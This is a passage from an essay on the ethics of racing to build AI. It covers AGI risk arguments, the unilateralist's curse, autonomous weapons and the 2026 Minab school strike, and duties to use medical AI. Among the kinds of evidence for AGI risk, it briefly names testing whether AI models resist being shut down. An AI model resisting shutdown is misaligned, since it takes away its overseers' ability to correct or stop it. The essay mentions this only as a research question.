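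Duncan thinks that this reply is too quick. He imagines an urn with one white marble and 999,999 black ones. One lottery ticket wins if a black marble is drawn, and the other wins if the white one is. Anyone would prefer the first ticket, even if the prize were infinite happiness and both tickets therefore had the same infinite expected value. So probabilities must matter even when the prize is infinite. Duncan suggests treating heaven as an enormous but finite good, so that a better chance of it is worth more. The wager then works only if a god who favors Christians is more probable than a god who favors skeptics, and he argues that nobody is in a position to say that.

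By the same reasoning, critics and advocates of AGI can't win the argument just by imagining a possible disaster, whether it is AGI killing everyone or an asteroid that only AGI could deflect. Each side has to show that the disaster it fears is more probable. They have a better chance of doing so than theologians, because people can test AI systems and find out what rival developers are doing.

Arguments over the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry, have run into the same difficulty. In *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, Turner and Hartzell (2004) discuss an extreme version that the philosopher Neil Manson calls the "catastrophe principle", which holds that the mere possibility that an activity will lead to catastrophe is reason enough to take precautions against it. Manson objects that the precautions might also lead to catastrophe.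 Turner and Hartzell point out that if the principle instead requires too much evidence of danger, it no longer covers the uncertain cases it was meant to cover. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, describes a related objection, that the principle is either vacuous or irrational depending on how one interprets it.

The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed giving more weight to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* explains the precautionary principle similarly, as advice to avoid a possible catastrophe even if taking the risk might bring substantial benefits. This reasoning helps a critic respond to an advocate who promises new comforts or greater wealth, but not to one who also predicts doom, for instance if an authoritarian state builds AGI first. People who present AGI as a defense against catastrophe therefore have a better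 answer to the precautionary principle than those who promise only benefits.

Several kinds of evidence could break the tie. Records may show how often the threat occurs without the new technology, as they do for pandemics. Researchers can test steps in each argument, such as whether models resist being shut down or whether AI helps laboratories make vaccines sooner. Dipert (2006) argues that the morality of preventive war depends on how well a state can justify its belief in the threat, and that whatever standard of evidence we choose, some preventive wars will meet it. The same may be true of building a dangerous technology. A critic who asks for strong evidence should therefore say how much would be enough.

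Timing can matter even when the risk from building AGI equals the risk it would remove. Suppose building AGI now has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and would remove a different 1% risk that is spread evenly over the next hundred years. Waiting five years exposes people to about 0.05 percentage points of that other risk. If five years of research would lower the danger of building from 1% to 0.9%, waiting is safer. But if all of the other risk falls within the next year, because a reckless rival is about to finish, waiting is much worse.

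### The unilateralist's curse

When several actors could each build something alone, a harmful project may go ahead even if none of them is selfish or biased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study cases where each actor wants what is best for everyone and acts on its own estimate of whether the project would be good. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. Since any one actor can carry out the project, it goes ahead if the most optimistic actor thinks it would be good.

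Suppose that a project is harmful, and that each of five laboratories independently has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or about 33%. The chance that at least one builds is therefore about 67%. For *N* actors who each have a chance *p* of making the mistake, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If the laboratories held a vote and respected the result, a harmful project would go ahead much less often:

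| Laboratories able to build | Chance that at least one builds | Chance that a majority votes to build |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 6% |
| 9 | 87% | 2% |

Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and it happened in 1859 because one landowner, Thomas Austin, thought it was a good idea. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss the physicist Rotblat, who realized in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and at first resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that the danger of a German bomb justified telling his colleagues, and Bostrom and colleagues say this started Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany had given up its own bomb effort.

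Believing in a duty to build makes the unilateralist's curse worse. A laboratory that thinks building is merely permissible can hold back out of respect for the others' doubts, but one that thinks building is obligatory may feel it has to go ahead despite them.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" as a remedy, under which actors in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They can share their information and reasoning, follow an existing law, or hold a vote. An actor that can't consult the others can ask how good the project would probably be if its own estimate were the highest. In one version of the paper's model with four actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate of the project's value is above zero by at least one standard deviation of the estimate's error.

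A vote limited to actors able to build leaves out anyone who thought the project was a bad idea and so never developed the ability. For example, a vote among leading AI companies would exclude every company that had refused on principle to build advanced AI, as well as billions of people the decision would affect.

The 67% figure holds only if the laboratories make their mistakes independently. If they read the same papers and hire from the same universities, they may all be wrong together. If they always agree, the chance that somebody builds is only 20%, but a vote would no longer help. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that the project is equally good or bad whoever carries it out, and a careful developer would deny this. But if several laboratories each judge how careful they are, the one most convinced that it must build has probably overrated itself.

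Lone dissenters have sometimes done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember such dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that a wider group of voters might have supported Ellsberg. Two internet forum posts also defend unilateral action. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues for the claim in its title, and *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse does not affect all agents as such. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational agents can allow for it. Even if acting alone has done more good than harm, that record is less reassuring about a project that could kill everyone, because people could not learn from the mistake.

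The curse applies to blocking things as well as building them. If a treaty to slow AI needs five governments to agree, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging a good treaty harmful, there is a 67% chance that at least one blocks it.

### Real differences between the actors

Defenders of a duty to build can reply that rivals are often not morally alike, even if each claims to be the good one. McMahan imagines that you will soon be temporarily paralyzed, and that your longtime enemy has written detailed plans to kill you while you are helpless. The police don't believe you, and only one hospital can keep you alive. McMahan thinks you would be justified in killing your enemy first. The enemy has no matching right to kill you, because the enemy's threat is unjust and yours is a response to it.

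A state that wants AGI to conquer its neighbors is likewise in a different moral position from one that wants it to protect them. "Build if that is the only way to stop an unjust conquest" is a universal principle, but only the protector has a duty under it. If two rivals really differ in this way, the aggressor's belief that it is in the right doesn't give it an equal duty. This is the most direct answer to the case of Northland and Southland, whose governments differed only in whom they trusted.

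McMahan expects that states would regularly misapply even a sound rule about preventive war, because they nearly always see themselves as defenders. Lee, in *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, adds that each preventive attack sets a precedent and gives other states a pretext for their own. Such attacks can also make rivals so afraid of a surprise attack that each is tempted to strike first. He prefers a clear ban on striking first to a conditional permission, because biased governments would decide whether they had met the conditions. Similarly, a country that announces a moral duty to build AGI before its enemies gives them an excuse to do the same and a reason to fear what it will do with its lead.

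A just cause for fighting an aggressor also doesn't determine what one may do to bystanders. McMahan asks what the people under attack have done to lose their protection from being attacked, and the enemy in his example has planned a murder. People in Brazil or Kenya have done nothing that would make it fair to expose them to the risk of an American or Chinese AGI accident, so even the better of the two rivals would have to justify that risk to them separately.

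### Duties that depend on what others will do

The other strong reply is that a duty can hold in the world as it is, even if it would be bad for everyone to act on it. Parfit distinguishes what we should all do if we knew that everyone would succeed in doing it from what each of us should do when some people will act wrongly. Perl's *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism* discusses one of Parfit's objections to the view that we should follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone accepted them. If everyone accepted a rule against ever using violence, nobody would need to defend themselves, so the view seems to require pacifism even in a world full of violent people. Perl defends theories of this kind, but most people would agree that one may use force against an attacker who has not accepted the rule.

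A careful developer can therefore admit that it would be best if nobody built AGI and still argue that it must build AGI because others will. Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't refute this argument or that of Glover's weapons scientist. A critic would have to dispute the prediction that others will build it, or show that joining them makes things worse.

But the rival can use the argument too. If each country says it must build because the other is building, both may be right, and both may keep building even though each would prefer that neither did. The duty then depends on a situation that both countries help to maintain, and each government has as strong a reason to change that situation as it has to build. If the rival offered to stop under an agreement that inspectors could reliably enforce, a government that refused would need a reason to build other than the rival's program.

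## AI weapons and the duty to protect soldiers

A government sends its soldiers into danger, so it owes them protection whatever its rivals are doing. The philosopher Bradley Strawser used this idea in a 2010 paper, *Moral Predators*, to argue that militaries have a duty to use remotely piloted drones.

Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, quotes Strawser's "principle of unnecessary risk", which applies when one person orders another to achieve a good goal. Other things being equal, whoever gives the order must choose means that are just and do not make the world worse. They must also not expose the other person to lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The argument for drones then runs as follows:

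1. When a military action is just, commanders must not expose soldiers to lethal risk that does nothing to help it succeed.
2. The pilot of a crewed aircraft runs such a risk, but a drone's pilot, who may be thousands of miles away, runs almost none.
3. For some missions, a drone can replace a crewed aircraft "without a significant loss of capability".

Therefore, for those missions, the military must use the drone.

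The first step requires a just cause. In an interview for UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*, Strawser gave the examples of Poland resisting Germany and Kuwait resisting Iraq, and he questioned the CIA's use of drones to kill suspected militants. The third step fails if, for example, an enemy can jam the drone's radio link. The argument is about how to carry out a mission that is already justified, so it gives no reason to start a war or invent a new weapon. A weapon that saved pilots but led to more wars might also break the condition against making the world worse.

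Strawser did not extend the duty to autonomous weapons. He told UConn Today that they scared him, because "You need to have a human agent involved who's morally responsible." In the 2010 paper he accepted that the principle counts in favour of them, but thought the objections overrode it.

### From drones to autonomous weapons

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose research the US Army helped to fund, argues that autonomous robots could fight with fewer deaths than human soldiers. Because a robot cannot be killed, he reasons, it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot.

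Robert Work, vice chairman of the US commission on AI, attacked opponents of autonomous weapons in 2019. According to Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots 'Unethical' & 'Immoral'*, he accused them of being willing to sacrifice American soldiers and civilians to prevent a weapon that might never exist. His main worry was that a broadly worded ban would also outlaw software that helps people find targets more precisely. At the time he doubted that fully independent weapons were feasible, or that the United States would use them. He went much further in 2021, when he called it a moral imperative to explore whether autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes.

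In the Atlantic Council article *Autonomous Weapons are the Moral Choice*, Hammes (2023) argues that it is "morally imperative" for democracies to develop and field autonomous weapons and, if necessary, use them. Hammes, a researcher at the US National Defense University, points out that militaries have had such weapons for decades. In 1979 the US Navy fielded a mine that released a torpedo when its sensors detected a target, and more than ten countries operate the Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts for radars by itself.

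In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), the philosopher Erich Riesen builds directly on Strawser's argument. He broadens the principle of unnecessary risk to cover psychological and moral risk as well as lethal risk. Drone pilots in Nevada are physically safe, but they can suffer from trauma and guilt, and they are to blame if they wrongly kill somebody. Using an autonomous weapon would spare them this if it obeyed the laws of war as reliably as the average human-controlled system. Riesen's argument therefore doesn't depend on the weapon making fewer mistakes than people do. He also thinks there are strong reasons to spend time and money developing a technology that might greatly reduce these risks in the future, so his argument covers research as well as use.

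Riesen's conclusion is more modest than Hammes's. He argues that countries should keep researching autonomous weapons and not ban them yet, but he leaves open whether, all things considered, anyone should use them. He also sets aside arms races, cost and military advantage, so his argument does not depend on what China or Russia does.

All these arguments should be judged against what a government can do without autonomous weapons. It can still use remotely piloted drones, which already remove most of the danger to pilots. Hammes gives the best reason to think that autonomy would save many more soldiers. In Ukraine both sides jam drones' radio links, and a drone that needs no link can keep working. Armies may also soon have thousands of drones in the air, too many for individual pilots. But Hammes limits his imperative to large conventional wars. He agrees that refusing autonomy was right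 in American counterterrorism, where analysts had days or weeks to study each target, and that it will remain right in those conditions.

### Whether machines make fewer mistakes

The 2015 American air attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, is a good example for Arkin's side. According to Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, a drone of Arkin's design would not have fired on the hospital on its own initiative, and would have warned a human operator that the attack might be a war crime. This is plausible if the machine has the hospital in its records, but a machine with outdated records may make the mistake faster than a person would.

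Something like this seems to have happened in Iran. When the United States and Israel attacked the country on February 28, 2026, American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and recommends targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. One of the first day's targets was a girls' elementary school in Minab, where the strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children.

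By late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike on an Iranian elementary school, so the public knows them only through press leaks. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarizes the American reports. The military had listed the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. An intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, expected the AI system Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information.

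People disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the software:

- The investigators reportedly blamed flawed intelligence, old images and too much reliance on AI. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds that the military had cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.
- Palantir's spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it.
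- David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believes that a human made the final decision. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) sets this beside a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school as a target.

These accounts are compatible. Maven could have recommended the school because of bad data, and a person could have approved the strike without checking. If so, no autonomous weapon chose the target at Minab. But an autonomous weapon relying on the same database could have hit the same school.

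People also make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. One strike therefore can't show that AI targeting is worse than human targeting. To find out, a military would have to compare similar strikes made with and without AI and examine whom each one killed. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries that don't assess the effects of their AI operations can't know whether the tools make things better or worse. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that would protect civilians.

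A lower error rate may not mean fewer mistakes in total. If AI halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but allows four times as many strikes, the number of wrong strikes doubles. A defender could answer that hitting more targets sooner will end the war sooner, but in Iran the fighting was still going on nearly nine months later. The news site Axios reported that by July the head of Central Command had told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

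### Moving risk from soldiers to civilians

Protecting soldiers can put civilians in more danger. In the Kosovo war of 1999, no NATO personnel died, but about 500 civilians did. The military ethicist Martin Cook observed that NATO's bombing would have been more precise if its aircraft had flown lower, but this would have put its pilots at greater risk. The philosopher Michael Walzer holds that soldiers must try to avoid killing civilians even if they have to accept some danger to do so.

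Olsthoorn replies that drones may spare soldiers this choice. A drone can fly low and slowly without risking a pilot, so its operators may see more clearly whom they are about to attack. It would be strange to send a crewed aircraft instead if that put both the crew and civilians in more danger. But people can still use an accurate weapon carelessly. In *Arguments against Drone Warfare*, van der Linden (2016) notes that the civilian share of deaths in the American drone campaign in Pakistan fell from around 22% in 2009 to 4% or less in 2013. He takes the fall as a sign that the United States did not take due care at first.

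The philosophers Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, offer a defence of autonomous weapons that takes this problem seriously. They reject the idea that saving lives overall is enough, and ask whether the weapons distribute risk fairly. They illustrate the difference with a population of 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so that one would expect 40 deaths. A government can choose among four policies:

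| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than E, but it does so by making a million people five times less safe than they were, which is hard to justify to them. Policy G is unequal too, but everybody is safer than before. H would be fairer than G, since it shares the same benefit equally, but it is not always available.

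Simpson and Müller compare autonomous weapons to policy G. The side that has them removes the risk to its own soldiers. If the weapons also kill fewer of the other country's civilians than an all-human army would, those civilians are safer as well, and have no good reason to prefer the human army. On this view, the weapons must meet two conditions:

- The risk to civilians must be lower than it would be from an all-human force.
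- The risk must be as low as is technologically feasible.

The second condition matters more now that remotely piloted drones are common. If an all-human force would wrongly kill 100 civilians in a campaign, remotely piloted drones 60, and autonomous weapons 80, the autonomous weapons would meet the first condition but fail the second. Simpson and Müller expect some autonomous weapons to meet both conditions, especially in the air, under water and in space, where civilians are few or easy to identify.

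A weapon that meets the two conditions is permissible only if nothing else counts decisively against it, and Simpson and Müller do not argue that anyone must build one. Riesen's principle can supply a reason for such a duty. If a weapon leaves foreign civilians safer and also protects the soldiers a government is responsible for, the government has at least a pro tanto duty to use it in a just war. This combined argument is the strongest case for AI weapons, because it does not rely on protecting soldiers by putting civilians at greater risk.

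Riesen also argues that robots could spare enemy soldiers' lives. Militaries should use nonlethal means when these achieve the goal without endangering their own side. Such means rarely meet this condition when human troops use them, but a robot can take the risk. The engineer John Canning has proposed a machine that would target people's weapons rather than the people. But if robots can disarm enemies safely, the argument supports building robots that disarm and counts against using robots that kill.

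### Who is responsible when the machine is wrong

Strawser's demand for a responsible human resembles an argument by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The designers couldn't predict what it would do, the commander didn't order the attack, and nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use the weapon if no one is responsible for what it does.

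Simpson and Müller answer with the case of child soldiers. A child may be too young to bear full responsibility for a killing, but the adults who armed the child are responsible. Likewise, officers and politicians who send out a machine that is not competent to fight are to blame for what it does. For ordinary malfunctions, they propose treating weapons like bridges. Regulators would set a required level of reliability, engineers would build to it, and users would stay within the stated limits. If a bridge falls because an engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If it falls in a once-in-300-years flood, perhaps nobody is to blame, and that does not make it wrong to have built the bridge.

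Hammes thinks the existing rules are enough, since a person activates each weapon and commanders answer for what their forces do. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the US commission NSCAI's 2021 report, takes a similar view. It accepts weapons that a human commander or operator has authorized, if they are properly designed and tested.

Riesen sees spreading responsibility as an advantage. He thinks that twice as much blame, like twice as much pain, is more than twice as bad to bear, so it is better for many people to bear a little than for one soldier to bear it all. But people who expect to bear only a little blame may take less care. Riesen accepts that this could happen with drone pilots but replies that it won't affect how a machine behaves. It could still affect the people who design, test and deploy the machine. At Minab, some officers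 reportedly trusted Maven to catch old data, while its maker considered this somebody else's job. Nine months after the strike, the US government had not publicly said who would answer for the mistake.

### If safer wars become more common

A government that expects few casualties may go to war more readily. Suppose a country fights one war a decade on average and loses 1,000 soldiers in it, while 3,000 civilians die. A new weapon halves the country's own losses per war and makes no difference to civilians. The deaths per decade then depend on how the weapon affects the number of wars:

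| Wars per decade | Own soldiers killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, without the weapon | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1, with the weapon | 500 | 3,000 |
| 1.2, with the weapon | 600 | 3,600 |
| 2, with the weapon | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.5, with the weapon | 250 | 1,500 |

If wars become twice as frequent, no soldiers' lives are saved overall and twice as many civilians die. Even a 20% increase in wars would kill 600 more civilians while saving 400 soldiers. A weapon that cut the country's own losses in each war by 90% would reduce its total losses until wars became ten times as frequent, but any increase in wars would kill more civilians. Simpson and Müller's first condition has the same problem if it is applied to a single war. A weapon that reduced civilian deaths in each war by 30% would still increase total civilian deaths by 40% if the number of wars doubled. They acknowledge that making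 it easier to go to war is a serious objection, but do not resolve it.

Some evidence supports this worry. Van der Linden argues that President Obama could announce the 2011 American intervention in Libya without seeking approval from Congress partly because it needed no troops on the ground. Gross (2016), in *The New Way of War*, reports that the United States made ten drone attacks in Pakistan from 2004 to 2007, 54 in 2009 and 122 in 2010. The number then fell to 27 by 2013, although the military still had drones available. The technology made attacks easier, but political decisions still determined how many there were.

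Riesen replies that the same objection applies to every technology that makes fighting safer, including drones and, presumably, body armor. Anyone who accepts those technologies needs evidence that autonomous weapons are different. This is a fair reply to people who accept drones, but it has less force against van der Linden, who wants to ban armed drones too.

The calculation also changes once the enemy has the weapon. Suppose that a rival copies it after the first war, and that the country then loses 1,200 soldiers in each later war. The weapon saved 500 lives in the first war, but each later war kills 200 more of the country's soldiers than a war did before the weapon existed. After three later wars, the country has lost more soldiers than if nobody had built the weapon. But if the rival would have built it anyway, an army without it might lose 2,000 soldiers per war, and building it would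 save 800 each time. Copying is realistic. Van der Linden notes that China and Iran both had long-range armed drones by 2016.

Supporters can reply that good weapons prevent wars. If a country can defend itself while losing few soldiers, its threat to fight back is more believable, which may deter an aggressor. In the last row of the table, where wars become half as frequent, the weapon saves both soldiers and civilians. This argument is most convincing for weapons that are much better at defending than attacking, such as systems that shoot down missiles. A weapon that also reduces an attacker's losses could tempt an aggressor as much as it deters one. NSCAI itself warned that unchecked use of autonomous weapons around the world could cause conflicts to escalate unintentionally.

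### Whether companies must supply the weapons

Unlike a technology company, the government can't excuse itself by saying that someone else will equip its troops, because no one else can. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue in *The Technological Republic* (2025) that Silicon Valley owes a debt to the country that made its success possible, and that its engineers have an obligation to help defend that country. They also think that AI weapons will be built anyway, and that what matters is who builds them and for what purpose.

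This argument is based on gratitude, so it does not depend on the company being the only possible rescuer. But a company could repay a debt to its country in other ways, such as paying its taxes, protecting hospitals from hackers, or making equipment that finds wounded soldiers. If AI weapons are coming in any case, any one company's contribution matters less unless its products are better or safer than its competitors'. Palantir also sells this kind of software to the military, so its leaders profit if others accept the argument.

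In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how much say a supplier should have in how the military uses its products. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence, but said that current models were not reliable enough to control them. The Pentagon answered that the law and the military, not a private company, should decide how to use a weapon. In February the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

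The Pentagon's position has some support, because voters can remove a government but not a company's executives. But the government's right to decide how to use a product does not give it a right to make a particular company supply that product. Strawser's principle does not support the Pentagon either, because an unreliable weapon may endanger the soldiers it is supposed to protect.

Refusing may also have changed little. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the administration acknowledged using Elon Musk's AI model Grok to enable strikes on Iran while defending his data center in a lawsuit. With another supplier available, it is harder to claim that American soldiers will die unless one particular company cooperates. But if the other supplier's model makes more mistakes, a careful company's refusal could leave both soldiers and civilians worse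 off.

### Rivals, treaties and the human supervisor

There is better evidence that rivals are already building autonomous weapons than that they are building AGI. Russia and Ukraine are both using drones in huge numbers, and each has a strong reason to make them work without a radio link. In 2019 China said it supported a ban on *using* fully autonomous weapons but kept the right to develop them. It is less clear that being first matters much, since other countries soon acquired their own armed drones, as they had with the atomic bomb.

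Whether rivals would keep developing AI weapons regardless of what the United States did depends partly on whether a treaty could work. NSCAI opposed a global ban and noted that nobody could yet verify compliance with limits on AI weapons. Hammes adds that earlier bans, such as a medieval pope's ban on crossbows, soon failed. Simpson and Müller cite the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines as a success. Hammes points out that armies still use these mines, but a treaty can save many lives even if not everyone obeys it.

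The duty to protect soldiers applies to every army with a just cause, though aggressors usually think their cause is just too. Hammes assigns the duty to democracies, and NSCAI offered a reason for treating the United States differently from its rivals. It judged that the Pentagon's procedures could ensure that its weapons were safe and lawful, and saw little evidence that competitors had equally rigorous procedures. But procedures depend on the people who carry them out. If cuts to the staff who protect civilians contributed to the Minab strike, a country can lose its claim to be the careful developer within a few years.

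A government's concern for its soldiers can also be a reason not to build a weapon. If two armies would each lose fewer soldiers without some weapon, both governments have a reason to agree to give it up. The computer scientist Stuart Russell is most worried about small, cheap drones that terrorists or brutal governments could use in swarms to kill large numbers of people. He told Breaking Defense that this objection does not apply to undersea weapons or fighter aircraft, and suggested that Work propose a treaty allowing the uses he considered beneficial. Such a treaty could allow many of the weapons that Simpson and Müller expect to meet their conditions.

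Just Security describes other proposals, from the Red Cross and a Swedish research institute, to limit where militaries may use autonomous weapons and require that a human can supervise them and switch them off. These rules would largely meet Strawser's objection. But Hammes's case for autonomy is strongest when jamming has cut the link between a weapon and its operator, and then no one can supervise the weapon or call it back.

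## Medical AI and the deaths caused by waiting

Medical AI is easier to defend than AI weapons, because most of the people it could harm are also people it could help, and a hospital can try it on some patients before using it on everyone. The argument for a duty to use it starts from the fact that hospitals know roughly how many breast cancers their radiologists will miss next year and how often staff will notice sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) too late. If a tool would catch some of these cases in time, prevent more deaths than it causes, and cost little to run, then a hospital that doesn't use it lets patients die whom it could easily have saved.

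Saying that a medical AI tool works might mean that it finds tumors on stored scans, helps doctors make more correct diagnoses, or reduces the number of patients who die. Waiting causes deaths only if the tool reduces the number of patients who die, which researchers have seldom measured.

*Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* (Prince, Ong and colleagues, 2026) bases the duty on the right to "the highest attainable standard" of health, which a United Nations treaty recognizes. Technology raises the standard that is attainable. Vaccines were once new, and governments now owe people access to them. If AI makes much better care possible at a reasonable cost, people will have a claim to that too. Governments would then have a duty not to restrict medical AI unnecessarily, and might have to invest in it. But this applies only to AI that significantly improves patients' health,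 and AI does not take priority over safe food and water. If a government can get the same benefit another way, it may often do that instead.

### Testing, approving, deploying and following

Medical AI could create duties for several different people, and each duty needs its own evidence:

- Developers, hospitals and research funders may have a duty to *test* a tool if there is a reasonable chance that it would help.
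- Regulators may have a duty to *approve* it if its benefits in a particular use outweigh its risks.
- Hospitals may have a duty to *deploy* it if it would help their own patients more than other uses of the money.
- Clinicians may have a duty to *follow* its advice if they would do better by accepting it than by relying on their own judgment.

People often use evidence for the first duty to argue for the others. In spring 2026, researchers reported that a large language model had outperformed physicians at tasks such as identifying likely diagnoses, in tests that partly used real emergency-room records. Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) concluded that the model deserved clinical testing, which is all that such a result can support.

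Approval does not show that a tool helps patients either. Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through a procedure that only requires the manufacturer to show that a product is much like one already on sale, according to epocrates. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that American regulators had authorized by December 2025. They could link only 34 to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time, and only three to a study of outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission, HealthDay reported. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarizes another study, which found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and most involved products that nobody had validated in clinical use. Approval alone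 therefore does not give hospitals a duty to buy a device.

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, the philosophers Bjerring and Busch argue that doctors have a duty to defer to an AI that is more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than a human expert. They reason that a family doctor who is unsure how to read a brain scan should adopt the opinion of an expert who has studied it, and should defer to a better AI for the same reason. They accept that other considerations can override this duty, perhaps including a patient's right to refuse AI-assisted diagnosis. They also think the duty conflicts with the ideal of doctor and patient deciding together, because a doctor who cannot see how the system reached its answer cannot discuss the reasons with the patient.

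The law may eventually move in the same direction. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* suggests that failing to use high-performing AI could become a breach of the duty of care, but warns experienced doctors not to follow it blindly. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that doctors are not automatically negligent when they decline to defer to an AI, however accurate it is on average.

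Even when an AI is more accurate than doctors on average, their duty to follow it every time depends on whether they can tell when it is wrong. Suppose that an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor in 85. Both are right in 80 cases, only the AI is right in 10, only the doctor is right in 5, and both are wrong in 5. A doctor who always follows the AI gets 90 right, but one who could recognize the 5 cases where only the doctor is right would get 95.

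In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks, including diagnosis, choosing tests and managing chronic disease. They write that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms people and AI working together, so doctors who try to correct its errors will probably make the results worse. Vinod Khosla founded the investment firm Khosla Ventures, which has the essay on its website, and Neal Khosla runs a health technology company, so both could profit if hospitals accept the argument.

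Doctors have a stake in the opposite conclusion. In a survey reported in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% said that physicians should keep the final say. The physician Robert Wachter agrees with the essay that AI will learn to make sense of messy real cases, but in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) he says he thinks the essay neglects what doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), two other physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue that somebody has to weigh a patient's circumstances, accept the risk and answer for the outcome. Their argument is a reason to keep a doctor responsible for treatment, but it doesn't show that the doctor should overrule a more accurate diagnosis from an AI.

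In experiments, faulty AI advice has made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes an experiment in Lahore, Pakistan, with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Half could consult an AI that was accurate throughout, and half could consult one that gave wrong suggestions in three of six cases. The first group averaged 84.9% on a test of diagnostic reasoning, and the second 73.3%. In a 2023 study of 457 American clinicians, systematically biased AI predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. A strict duty to follow AI advice would make such errors more common whenever a model is faulty, and clinicians may have no way of knowing that it is.

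### Better detection and fewer deaths

A sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic medical records, shows what can go wrong when hospitals deploy AI before checking how well it works. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the model when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) examined its performance in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, despite raising alerts in 18% of all stays. Of the 2,552 sepsis cases, it flagged only 183 in which doctors had not given antibiotics in time. Epic later revised the model, so these figures are weak evidence about the current software, but hospitals had relied on the earlier version for years without knowing how poorly it could perform.

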